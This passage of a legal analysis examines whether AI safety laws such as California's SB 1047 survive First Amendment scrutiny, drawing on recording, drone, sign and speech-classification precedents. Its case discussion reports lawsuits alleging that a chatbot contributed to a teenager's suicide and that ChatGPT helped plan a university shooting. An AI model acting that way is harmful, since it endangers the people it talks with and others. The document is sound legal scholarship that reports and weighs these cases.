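Oregon's law applies even to people who have not trespassed. It generally requires anyone who records an in-person conversation to notify the other people in it, even in a public place. In *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* (2025), a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges upheld the law in a challenge by a group known for undercover recordings. The majority considered it content-neutral because the duty to give notice does not depend on what people are talking about. Rose distinguished the case from her own, noting that the Ninth Circuit had found the law sufficiently tailored to privacy because it required notice and not consent. Federal trial judges in California must follow both this decision and *Wasden*.

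### Drones

A drone can record private property without its operator entering it. Texas restricts using drones to capture images of people or private property for surveillance, and separately bans low flights over sites such as prisons. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023), the Fifth Circuit upheld both rules. It treated the flight ban as unrelated to speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny to the image restriction and, as the Eighth Circuit recounted in *Reynolds*, found that Texas would protect privacy less effectively without it.

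A flight rule may still restrict speech in practice. *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction* (Cope, 2026) describes a brief that civil-liberties and photographers' groups filed with the federal appeals court in Washington. The groups want the court to set aside a Federal Aviation Administration restriction on drone flights, which they argue violated the right to record law enforcement. They treat a rule about aircraft as a restriction on newsgathering, much as a developer might treat a rule about computing as a restriction on a model's answers.

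The Fourth Circuit's *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter* (2024) concerned information that software produces from recordings. Michael Jones, a drone photographer, wanted to sell aerial maps that customers could use for measurements. North Carolina's licensing board told him that this was surveying, which required a license he did not have. The court treated the licensing rule as regulating a profession and affecting speech only incidentally. It applied a relaxed form of intermediate scrutiny and upheld the rule, which still allowed Jones to take and sell ordinary photographs.

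A state could cite *Ritter* to argue that it may require qualifications before a business sells computed information that people rely on. But the decision depends on classifying the work as professional conduct, and two years later the Supreme Court made that classification harder to justify in *Chiles*. Measured maps are further from ordinary speech than a counselor's conversation, so *Ritter* may well remain good law, but it is now a riskier precedent for licensing AI models.

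### Subjects and methods

The standard of review explains many of the outcomes, but not all of them.

| Law | What it restricted | Scrutiny | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Collecting data about land after crossing private land | Strict | Struck down |
| Idaho | Recording a farm's operations without consent | Strict | Struck down |
| Illinois | Audio recording without everyone's consent | Intermediate | Blocked for open recording of police |
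| North Carolina, property | Recording in nonpublic areas, mostly for use against the owner | Intermediate | Blocked for newsgathering |
| Iowa | Using a camera while trespassing | Intermediate | Upheld |
| Oregon | Recording conversations in person without notice | Intermediate | Upheld |
| Texas | Capturing drone images for surveillance | Intermediate | Upheld |
| North Carolina, maps | Selling measured maps without a license | Relaxed intermediate | Upheld |

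Both laws that named a subject failed, as did two that did not. Illinois punished people for openly recording officials at work in public, where the officials' claim to privacy was weak. North Carolina's main recording provisions depended on whether the person used the information against the owner, so they burdened critics most. The neutral laws that survived protected a landowner, a person in a conversation or a customer relying on a map, and they left other ways to gather the same information.

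### Training a model and making a recording

If training is like recording, developers can use these cases to argue that the First Amendment covers it. The comparison works best with Lucero's reason for protecting the creation of speech. A state that could forbid training would control all of a model's later answers without regulating any of them, just as a state that could forbid filming would control what people publish. Rose's ruling also helps developers. She cited *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021), in which the Eighth Circuit protected a resident's recordings, though they were not expressive in themselves, because the resident made them to inform the public about a local dispute. Under that reasoning, a developer would have to show that training leads to protected speech, not that adjusting model weights expresses an idea. Whether training leads to protected speech depends on whether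 a model's outputs are speech at all.

McKeown's reason fits training less well. The activist in the Idaho dairy decided to film the cows and knew what was on the video. A developer also chooses which texts to include and which answers to reward, and some of these choices resemble an editor's. But a capability trigger may apply because of an ability, such as guiding a user through a laboratory procedure, that nobody chose and that the developer discovered only by testing. It would be strange to call that ability the developer's expression before the developer knew it existed. McKeown's reason fits better when a company deliberately trains a model on virology papers for biologists to use.

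Lucero's treatment of water samples suggests another difficulty. A sample contains information that someone can extract later, but he protected taking one only because the statute also required a written record of the location. Model weights are similar, since a person learns almost nothing by reading them. A developer would reply that a sample yields no information until a laboratory tests it, whereas a model can produce plain English answers as soon as someone runs it.

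If a court extended these cases to training, the kind of trigger would matter a great deal. Skavdahl and McKeown both found laws content-based because officials had to examine the content of what someone had recorded. Officials would likewise have to examine the content of a model's answers to apply a knowledge trigger, but not to apply an action trigger.

A compute trigger is closest to the laws of Iowa and Oregon, because it limits a method of making information, whatever the subject. Unlike the broad travel ban in *Zemel*, it applies specifically to training, so a developer could argue that it singles out the creation of speech, as Iowa singled out cameras. Iowa's law was easier to defend in one respect, because it applied only to people who were already trespassing. Rose relied on this when she distinguished a Supreme Court decision protecting speakers on public sidewalks. A developer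 training a large model on lawfully obtained data has broken no law. The state would do better to cite Oregon's law, which covers people who are lawfully present but requires them only to give notice. Requiring a safety review is more expensive for the developer than requiring notice, but it still lets the developer train and release the model.

Wyoming could not explain why it punished data collectors more harshly than hunters who committed the same trespass. By the same reasoning, a legislature that singles out AI models with a knowledge trigger would need evidence that the models give would-be attackers help that books and search engines do not. It would also need to explain why punishing the attackers would not be enough. That is easier to explain for biological weapons than for trespass, because people may already have died in an epidemic by the time anyone is prosecuted.

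## California's SB 1047 and whether model outputs are speech

Before a court can protect training as a step toward speech, it must decide whether a model's outputs are speech. Legal scholars debated this question in 2024, when California nearly enacted SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The legislature passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so no court ruled on it.

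### From hazardous capabilities to critical harms

Every version of the bill combined a compute trigger with a test of how much harm a model could do. The March 2024 draft, summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Its central term was "hazardous capability". A model had one if certain harms would be significantly harder to cause without it:

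- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- damage on the same scale from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person;
- comparably severe threats to public safety.

Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out such a capability, with a margin for safety. If it could, it certified this to a new state office under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other safety duties. Otherwise, it had to prepare safeguards and a way to shut the model down, test the model after training, and withhold it while an unreasonable risk remained.

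Legislators later dropped this sworn prediction about a model that did not yet exist. By June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it referred to "critical harms" instead of hazardous capabilities. It no longer exempted models that developers had certified as safe. Developers of models above the threshold all needed a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

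The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required "reasonable care" instead. Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Each year a senior officer had to sign a statement for the attorney general about the harms the model might cause and how the officer had checked compliance. The bill therefore used a compute trigger to determine which developers had duties and a capability trigger to determine which models they had to withhold. The compute trigger was itself partly a proxy for capability, because from 2027 a state agency would have revised the compute threshold to keep it targeted at models that posed a significant risk.

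The final definition of critical harm combined an action trigger and a knowledge trigger by including catastrophic damage from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. That exclusion would have helped California explain why it was regulating models and not libraries. But to apply it, officials would have had to compare a model's answers with published material, and courts counted a similar need to examine content against the Wyoming and Idaho recording laws.

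The legislature's findings would have helped California defend SB 1047 in court. Legislators cited weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks and, unlike Vermont's legislators in *Sorrell*, did not object to anyone's opinions.

### Weights that nobody writes or reads

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein defended SB 1047 against the free-speech objection in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, although they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. When they wrote the article, the bill still let developers certify that a model had no hazardous capability.

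They argued that no person writes model weights or can read them. At the time, leading experts had needed months just to begin to understand a medium-sized model. Under the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, someone must intend to convey a particular message and the audience must be likely to understand it. A file of weights meets neither requirement. They concluded that SB 1047 restricted the release of weights because of what weights do, and that courts had upheld this kind of restriction even for source code, which programmers can read.

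They argued that outputs don't express any human's view either. Developers design a general-purpose model to discuss almost anything, including subjects its engineers know nothing about. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, or name Paul as the best Beatle even though everyone at OpenAI might disagree.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein classed models as tools for expression, which usually get intermediate scrutiny or something close to it, and they expected SB 1047 to survive that scrutiny. They still wanted models to have some protection. They agreed that a court should strike down a law barring models from criticizing the government, and they thought a version of SB 1047 would fail if officials rejected every safety certification unread.

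They use a comparison with a ban on burning to answer the objection that such a law could keep a model off the market entirely. Suppose a regulator requires experts to try to get each model to produce a new bioweapon design, and a developer cannot stop its model from complying. The developer might have to shelve the model until safety methods improve. Similarly, a state prone to wildfires may ban all burning in a dry year, even if this temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies.

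The comparison to a burning ban suits an action trigger, and Justice Kennedy used a similar example in *Sorrell*. It is less convincing for a model that fails the test because of what it explains. An official can enforce a burning ban without considering what a fire means, but an expert has to read the design a model produces to judge whether it would work. A protester can also wait for the weather to change and the ban to end. A developer could have waited much longer because, as the three scholars acknowledged, nobody knew a reliable way to stop users from circumventing a model's safeguards.

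### Weights as a compilation of speech

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who lectures at Columbia Law School, replied in July 2024. Earlier that month the Supreme Court had decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about state limits on how social media companies moderate content. The majority said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity, and Paradis thought that training a language model fit that description.

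Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguished the weights from the algorithms that run on them. Algorithms are instructions, and courts generally review limits on distributing instructions under the milder *O'Brien* test. The weights are data that represent a body of text, which is speech. People choose that text and decide how much each part should count, as an editor would. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's.

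Paradis also argued that speech remains protected in a format people cannot read, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable without a machine. He conceded that training transforms text far more than ordinary compression does, and that weights generally do not convey distinct ideas. But he found nothing in existing law that makes either fact matter, and the Supreme Court protects music even though it has no literal meaning.

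The first of those concessions may matter more than Paradis acknowledged. A music disc plays back what somebody recorded, so a court that protects the music has an obvious reason to protect the disc. A capability trigger depends on what a model can answer, and those answers may not appear anywhere in the training text. His argument about curation would be much stronger against a law that dictated which books developers include in that text.

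On Paradis's view, a compute trigger is harder to defend than some rules about dangerous knowledge. He would apply strict scrutiny to a law regulating the size of language models, as he would to one regulating the resolution of images. Yet he thought existing doctrine would support a law against AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs.

Content-neutral limits on speech face only intermediate scrutiny. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court used that test to uphold New York City's control over the sound equipment at concerts in Central Park. A rule about a model's size is more like a rule about a concert's volume than a ban on a song. Even if weights are speech, intermediate scrutiny seems the more likely standard for a compute trigger.

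The law on editorial judgment is also unsettled for social media. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a commentary that strongly objects to the decision, the court treated blocking speech as protected by the First Amendment, but not recommending it. Capability triggers concern a model's answers, and if other courts follow this decision, developers may find it harder to claim editorial judgment for those answers than for the model's refusals.

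### The user's right to receive information

The Constitution also protects people who want to read and listen. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that users' rights to listen and to speak could protect AI output, in addition to any rights of the model's creators. This argument does not require the model to have rights or each answer to have a human author.

Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The federal government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter the country, but the Supreme Court recognized that the professors had a right to hear him. Sunstein reasons that a law against AI criticizing the president would violate the rights of the people who use AI, even though AI itself has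 no rights. He would also presume that a ban on AI discussing foreign policy is invalid, because it singles out a subject. He considers a pause on AI, or a flat ban on certain kinds of it, content-neutral, which conflicts with Paradis's view of compute triggers. However, he considers it an open question whether people have a First Amendment right to receive something from AI.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, is more confident. He wrote the paper for TechFreedom, whose president read *Sorrell* broadly in 2011. Barthold leaves *Mandel* out of his main list of precedents because the government won that case. He prefers *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court relied on the recipient's rights to strike down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad.

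One objection is that the right to receive information may cover only what is left after the state has regulated the source. Barthold responds with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted under a city ordinance of possessing an obscene book. The Court struck down the ordinance because a bookseller liable for the contents of every book would stock fewer of them, leaving the public with less to read. This reasoning works against a law that punishes a developer for every bad answer, but it is weaker against the final version of SB 1047, which required only reasonable care.

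Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), accepts that users have an interest in listening but argues that it gets weaker protection. He divides the First Amendment into a core, which is protected speech, and a penumbra of things that help produce it, such as listening, loudspeakers and theaters. Courts review limits on the penumbra more leniently. Salib puts AI outputs there because no one with First Amendment rights communicates through them. In his view, a developer does not speak through its model any more than a parent speaks through a child, and a user who asks a question is not the author of the reply. He says that the most effective safety laws would struggle in court if outputs were protected speech. Salib advises the Center for AI Safety, whose action fund co-sponsored SB 1047.

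The precedents do not settle the dispute. *Mandel* supports Salib's position because the Court recognized the professors' right but accepted a "facially legitimate" reason for overriding it. However, the case also involved the government's unusually broad power over immigration. Barthold can cite *Lamont*, where the Court found even the small burden of returning a postcard too great, but that law targeted political propaganda, and instructions for growing a pathogen need not contain any political opinion.

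The user's right is the most important of these arguments for a challenge based on *Sorrell*. Kennedy wrote about information, which can be valuable to its recipient even if no one meant to express it. If the claim belongs to the user, it no longer matters that the developer trained its model to refuse or discovered an ability only by testing. Kennedy's comparison with ink would also apply, because the state would be restricting weights to prevent people from learning something.

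The argument is also awkward for developers because the users who want the restricted information include the people the state has most reason to fear. A vaccine researcher who needs detailed answers about a virus would be a much more sympathetic plaintiff than the developer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Courts have given only tentative answers. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had been talking to a company chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked for dismissal, arguing that the First Amendment barred all such private claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

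In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let the case proceed. Courthouse News quotes her as "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech." The company had compared its product to other media that the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that she needed to know how chatbots resembled those media, and that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

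Conway's ruling was provisional. AP's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* describes it as a rejection "at least for now". She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, which left open the argument that would help developers most in a *Sorrell* challenge. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes her reasoning but also interprets her answer as only a possible no.

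The free-speech group FIRE asked for prompt review by an appeals court. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) objects to the trial judge's reliance on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves moderation decisions to an AI tool. Barthold considers requiring such a choice wrong in law and unworkable in practice. The parties later settled, so *Garcia* remains one trial judge's early view in a private lawsuit. The case did not involve a legislature singling out a subject.

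A suit against OpenAI involves facts closer to a knowledge trigger. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she told a federal court the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Even if she wins, a safety law could still face a First Amendment challenge, because a court can hold a company responsible for helping with a particular crime without deciding that model outputs in general are not speech.

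Some lawyers reject an all-or-nothing answer. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a September 2026 panel in Washington that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but that neither "everything is speech" nor "it's not speech" is right (NetCaucus, 2026).

### Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic won a First Amendment case against the federal government in August 2026, but the case concerned the company's own statements. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended those limits. The day after one of his statements, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors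 not to do business with it.

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The protected speech was what the company told officials and the public to explain its limits. Lin described the limits themselves as purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems.

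The government argued that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin found that it had not proved this. If she had regarded the refusal, or the design of Claude, as expression, she would have had much less reason to separate the refusal from the public criticism. Anthropic also alleged content and viewpoint discrimination, but Lin left those theories undecided in a footnote. A developer could cite the order if a state used a safety law to punish it for criticizing officials, but the order does not support a claim that training a model is speech.

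### Coverage and the three sample clauses

The sample clauses require a safety review before a developer releases a model. The level of scrutiny a court would likely apply depends on which theory of First Amendment coverage it accepts.

| Answer on coverage | Knowledge trigger | Action trigger | Compute trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs are nobody's protected speech, and models are tools | Intermediate or lower | Intermediate or lower | Intermediate or lower |
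| Users have a full right to receive outputs | Probably strict | Probably intermediate | Intermediate |
| Weights are speech that the developer compiled | Probably strict | Disputed | Probably intermediate |

If models are only tools, all three clauses would probably survive, because the review is a mild burden and preventing mass casualties is an important interest. A developer would do better to challenge a heavier duty, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

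If users had a full right to receive model outputs, the clauses would affect that right differently. The knowledge trigger would restrict what users could learn. The action trigger may not affect any reader's rights, because the commands that carry out a break-in go to a computer. The compute trigger would still delay all of a large model's outputs to users, whatever their subject.

If weights are compiled speech, all three clauses delay publication, so Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to each. A court that followed *Ward* would probably treat the compute trigger as content-neutral, and it could treat the action trigger as a rule about what the weights do. The knowledge trigger would be the hardest to defend, since the state would be reviewing compiled speech because of its subject.

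## Reed v. Town of Gilbert applied to dangerous subjects

If a court accepts that a model's outputs or weights are speech, it must then decide whether the law singles out that speech by its content. For the sample knowledge trigger, the answer depends largely on whether "biological weapon" refers to a topic of speech or a physical danger, and it could be read either way. The Supreme Court's main test for telling content-based laws from neutral ones comes from Reed v. Town of Gilbert, a dispute over a church's roadside signs.

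### The church signs

Good News Community Church in Gilbert, Arizona, owned no building and held its Sunday services in schools and other borrowed places. Every Saturday its members put up 15 to 20 signs with the time and place of the next service, and they took the signs down around midday on Sunday. The town required permits for outdoor signs but exempted 23 categories, each with its own limits. Three of them mattered in the case:

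- Ideological signs could measure up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely.
- Political signs could measure up to 32 square feet in some places, but only around elections.
- Signs directing people to an event run by a church or other nonprofit could measure 6 square feet, and could stay up from 12 hours before the event until an hour after it.

After town officials cited the church twice and confiscated one of its signs, the church and its pastor, Clyde Reed, sued. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Ninth Circuit sided with the town because Gilbert did not object to anyone's message and an official could classify a sign with only a quick look.

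All nine justices ruled for the church. Justice Thomas, writing for six of them, held that a law is content-based on its face if it applies to speech because of the topic, idea or message. A law can do this openly, by naming a subject, or more subtly, by defining speech by its function or purpose, as Gilbert did when it defined political signs as those "designed to influence the outcome of an election". As Thomas noted, the town would have applied different limits to a sign announcing a book club meeting on the philosopher John Locke's work, a sign urging a vote for a follower of Locke, and a sign setting out a view of government based on Locke's theory.

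Gilbert's innocent motive made no difference because, Thomas reasoned, a future official who disliked the church's teachings could use the same code to make its services harder to find. If a law's text distinguishes speech by its content, a court applies strict scrutiny whatever the legislature's motive.

Thomas also wrote that a law with neutral text can be content-based if the government can't justify it without referring to what the speech says, or passed it because it disagreed with the message. Such a law also gets strict scrutiny, so a legislature has to pass both tests. Good intentions can help it pass this second test, but not the first, which looks only at the law's text.

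### When an official has to read the message

A year before *Reed*, the U.S. Supreme Court used a practical test for content-based laws in *McCullen v. Coakley*. Massachusetts kept most people out of marked zones around abortion clinic entrances, and abortion opponents who wanted to talk to patients there sued. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law would be content-based if officials had to "examine the content of the message" to decide whether someone had broken it. Officials did not have to do this, because a person could break the law by standing silently in a zone.

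Roberts added that the law would not have been neutral if Massachusetts had been worried about the direct impact of speech on its audience, such as offense or discomfort. The state was concerned about crowding, which blocks a sidewalk regardless of what people are saying. The Court still struck down the law because it restricted more speech than the state's aims required.

The Fifth Circuit later came close to treating a law as content-based whenever an official had to read a message to apply it. Austin, Texas, let businesses put up digital signs on their own premises but did not let billboard companies digitize signs that advertised things elsewhere. The appeals court held that the code was content-based because an official had to read a billboard to know which rule applied, and it struck the code down.

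The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022). Justice Sotomayor wrote for five justices that the appeals court's rule was "too extreme" a reading of precedent. An official in Austin read a billboard only to check whether it advertised something at the same location. The billboard's subject made no difference, so the code worked like an ordinary rule about where people may put signs.

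Sotomayor's main example was solicitation. People have to listen to a speaker to know that he is asking for money, yet the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) noted that it had long allowed neutral limits on such requests. She also narrowed Thomas's remark about function and purpose. A legislature cannot avoid *Reed* by replacing a subject with a function that covers the same speech, but a rule is not content-based merely because it mentions a function. Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett.

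Judges struck down the recording laws of Wyoming and Idaho partly because officials had to look at what someone had recorded to apply them. *City of Austin* weakens that reason, but both laws also named a subject, so they would probably still fail today.

### TikTok, age checks and talk therapy

In two 2025 cases, the Supreme Court avoided strict scrutiny for laws about the internet. *TikTok v. Garland* concerned an act of Congress that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the act burdened speech. It accepted the justification that China could collect data on the app's American users. Because this justification did not depend on what anyone posted, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the act.

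*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* is harder to reconcile with *Reed*, because Texas's age-check law applied to websites that published sexual material, which is a subject. Carlton Fields' *Top First Amendment Cases of the 2024-2025 Supreme Court Term* points out that the Court had applied strict scrutiny in two earlier cases to federal laws on children's access to pornography. In *Paxton*, the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental because children have no right to see the material.

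Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026) describes the two decisions as a more regulator-friendly approach to the internet. That fairly describes the results, but each decision depended on something that a knowledge trigger may lack. Congress could explain its fear of Chinese data collection without mentioning anybody's speech, and Texas could rely on an established rule that some sexual material is unprotected when the viewer is a child. A state that wanted to follow Texas would first have to show that would-be attackers have no right to weapons instructions, and then that the burden on other users is only incidental. Its best support would be the rule that speech integral to crime is unprotected.

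In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the 2026 case about a Colorado law restricting a counselor's talk therapy, the Supreme Court reaffirmed *Reed*'s rule that laws regulating speech by subject matter are presumptively unconstitutional. NetChoice would extend the decision to limits on what AI systems may recommend, but such limits, unlike the Colorado law, need not favor one opinion over another.

Justice Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles* is still the clearest sign that the test may loosen. As a recent example of a milder approach, she cited *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), in which the Court declined to apply strict scrutiny to a trademark rule that was content-based but viewpoint-neutral. She had made a similar argument in *Reed*, where only two other justices joined her, but she accepted there that a law restricting all discussion of nuclear power should get strict scrutiny. A knowledge trigger for nuclear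 weapons would not stop people or models from discussing nuclear power, so it could well get a milder test under her approach.

### The two clauses, word by word

The sample clauses require a safety review before a developer releases a model that "can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon" or that "can break into defended networks unaided". A court would look at the words that define the covered models.

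| Words | What someone has to find out | Does it depend on a message? |
|---|---|---|
| "can give ... help" | Whether a user would receive something useful | Yes, if the help consists of information |
| "expert-level" | How good the answers are | Yes, since only the answers show it |
| "in making" | What a user could do with the answers | Disputed, because it describes a function |
| "a biological weapon" | Which answers count | Disputed, because it may name a subject or a physical object |
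| "can break into" | Whether the model got in | No |
| "defended networks" | How well the target was protected | No |
| "unaided" | Whether a person steered the model | Only to find out who did the work |

The action clause is fairly easy to classify. To establish that a model broke into a network, a tester can check the network, for example by looking for a file that the model could have reached only from inside. The tester may read the model's commands to make sure nobody helped, but this resembles reading a billboard to find out where the advertised business is. Because of the word "unaided", the clause also doesn't cover a model that only explains to a person how to break in.

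A model that can break into networks can probably also explain how to do it, so the action clause may delay some speech about hacking. In *McCullen*, Massachusetts's buffer zones restricted speech about abortion more than other speech, but the Court held that such an uneven effect does not make a neutral law content-based. The state can also justify the action clause by the harm break-ins cause, without mentioning speech.

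The knowledge clause is harder because the words "in making a biological weapon" describe both what the information is about and what somebody could do with it.

### The case that "biological weapon" names a subject

A developer could compare two models that are equally good at explaining laboratory work. One gives expert help with brewing beer, and the other with growing a pathogen for use as a weapon. The clause applies only to the second, and the models differ only in what their answers are about. The developer could therefore argue that the clause is as plainly content-based as Gilbert's sign code, and that the state's good reasons are irrelevant to whether it is content-based.

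The state might reply that the clause is about a function, helping someone make a thing, and that *City of Austin* allows such rules. The developer could answer with Sotomayor's own examples. The Court upheld a Minnesota rule that confined solicitation at the state fair to fixed locations, because it applied to everyone who wanted to raise money, for whatever cause. In 1940 it struck down a law against soliciting for religious causes. A clause about help in making one kind of weapon is closer to the religious solicitation law, though the state could bring it closer to the Minnesota rule by covering help in making anything that could kill thousands of people.

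*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld the federal ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups, helps the developer even more here. The statute named no topic, but it barred advice drawn from specialized knowledge and allowed advice drawn from general knowledge. Whether the plaintiffs could speak to these groups therefore depended on what they said, and the Court held that the ban regulated their speech by its content. The phrase "expert-level" in the knowledge clause draws nearly the same line between specialized and general knowledge.

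The clause may also fail *Reed*'s second test. The state fears what users will do after reading a model's answers, and a developer would argue that this is a concern about the impact of speech on its audience.

### The case that it names a danger

The state could argue that the clause depends on what a model's answers would enable someone to do, not on their topic. A model can recount the history of germ warfare, explain the treaties against it, defend or attack a government's biodefense program, and help a novelist plot a story about an epidemic without being covered. Even a model that discusses biological weapons constantly is not covered if its instructions would fail in a laboratory, while one whose answers never use the word "weapon" is covered if they would guide someone to a working one. A clause about the topic would apply to the first of these models and not to the second.

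On this view, the important fact is whether the instructions work. Sotomayor allowed Austin to read a billboard's message to determine where the thing it advertised was located, and the state would argue that it may likewise read a model's answers to determine whether following them would produce a weapon. It would add that *Reed* was meant to prevent officials from shaping public debate, and that a working protocol does not contribute to that debate.

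The state can also distinguish the harm it fears from the impact on an audience that Roberts described in *McCullen*. His examples were offense and discomfort, which listeners suffer merely by hearing the words. A protocol causes harm only later, through a pathogen that infects people who never saw the model's answer.

This argument is reasonable, but *Holder* weakens it. There, too, the government was worried about violence rather than ideas, and its ban let people praise the groups in public, but the Court still held that the ban was content-based. A court can use a map to check whether a billboard advertises something nearby, but it has to judge the substance of instructions to decide whether they work. If model outputs are speech, a court following current precedent would more likely than not call the knowledge clause content-based.

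### Testing a model and reading its messages

Specialists who grade a model's answers about weapons are literally examining the content of messages. Under the sample clause they work for the developer, while Roberts was writing about enforcement authorities. But if the state accused a developer of skipping a required review, an official would have to show that the model could give expert-level help, normally by reading its answers.

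A developer could avoid this by giving novices a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills, letting half of them use the model, and counting how many in each group succeed. The testers would then measure a physical result instead of grading answers. This would strengthen the state's argument that it is concerned with danger, but it probably would not change the outcome. *City of Austin* shows that a rule is not content-based just because someone must read a message to apply it, and by the same logic, a rule does not become neutral just because the testers avoid reading. The clause would still apply because of the information that a model can pass on, however the testers detected it.

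The test answers are also unusual messages, because the developer asks for them and only its own staff read them. A state could compare the testing to a crash test, in which a carmaker wrecks a few cars to learn how the rest will behave. The comparison fits the testing better than the duty that follows from it, because that duty delays users who want to ask the model questions.

### A duty to review and a ban

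Imposing only a mild duty does little to change the level of scrutiny. The town of Gilbert limited the size, number and hours of the church's signs without banning them, and the Court still applied strict scrutiny. *Paxton* likewise states that burdens on fully protected speech get the same scrutiny as bans.

In *Reed*, Justice Breyer repeated his warning from *Sorrell* about the threat to routine regulation. He listed ordinary duties that depend on content, including what companies must tell investors, the seatbelt briefing on some flights, and signs telling petting zoo visitors to wash their hands. He made the point again in *City of Austin*, where he joined the majority only because *Reed* was binding and wrote that "the First Amendment is not the Tax Code." A mandatory safety review would fit easily on his list. Courts uphold many of the duties he named, but often under the milder rules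 for commercial speech and factual disclosures, which would not cover a model's answer to a biology question.

The difference between a review and a ban matters more at the last step, when a court compares the law with the alternatives. A developer that has to complete a review can still release its model afterwards, even unchanged, so the state has a much better case for requiring a review than for banning release.

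### Whether the knowledge clause could survive strict scrutiny

Laws often fail strict scrutiny, but the justices have left some room for safety laws. Thomas wrote in *Reed* that a sign law narrowly aimed at protecting drivers and pedestrians might well survive it, and gave the example of signs that mark hazards. Kagan, dissenting in *Paxton*, wrote that the test "need not be a death sentence" for a state that takes care over its methods, as quoted in Communications Daily's *SCOTUS Rules 6-3 to Uphold Texas Age-Verification Law for Porn-Site Access* (2025). Few would deny that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the outcome would depend on whether the rule is narrowly tailored.

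*Holder* is the state's main precedent. The Court accepted that even the plaintiffs' advice on settling disputes peacefully could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. It also stressed that the law left people free to write and say what they liked about the groups, so long as they did not work under a group's direction or in coordination with it. If the government could criminalize advice about peaceful methods, a state might reasonably expect to be allowed to require a safety check on advice about mass killing.

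The comparison with *Holder* has weaknesses. The listeners in that case were organizations the government had already identified as terrorists, while the knowledge clause applies to a model that almost everyone will use for something else. The Court also deferred to the federal executive, so Congress could defend a knowledge trigger more easily than California could, especially if federal agencies supplied evidence about what specific models could do.

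#### Information that is already public

Some expert information about dangerous pathogens is in journals and textbooks. The sample clause makes no exception for it, so a model could trigger the review by repeating published work. A developer would call this useless as well as restrictive, because a would-be attacker could read the same articles. The developer could also cite the ground on which Gilbert lost *Reed*. The town said its sign limits protected traffic safety and the town's appearance, but it allowed larger signs of other kinds that were just as distracting and ugly. Justice Thomas called the code "hopelessly underinclusive". A state that reviews AI models but does not restrict libraries holding the same information may look equally inconsistent.

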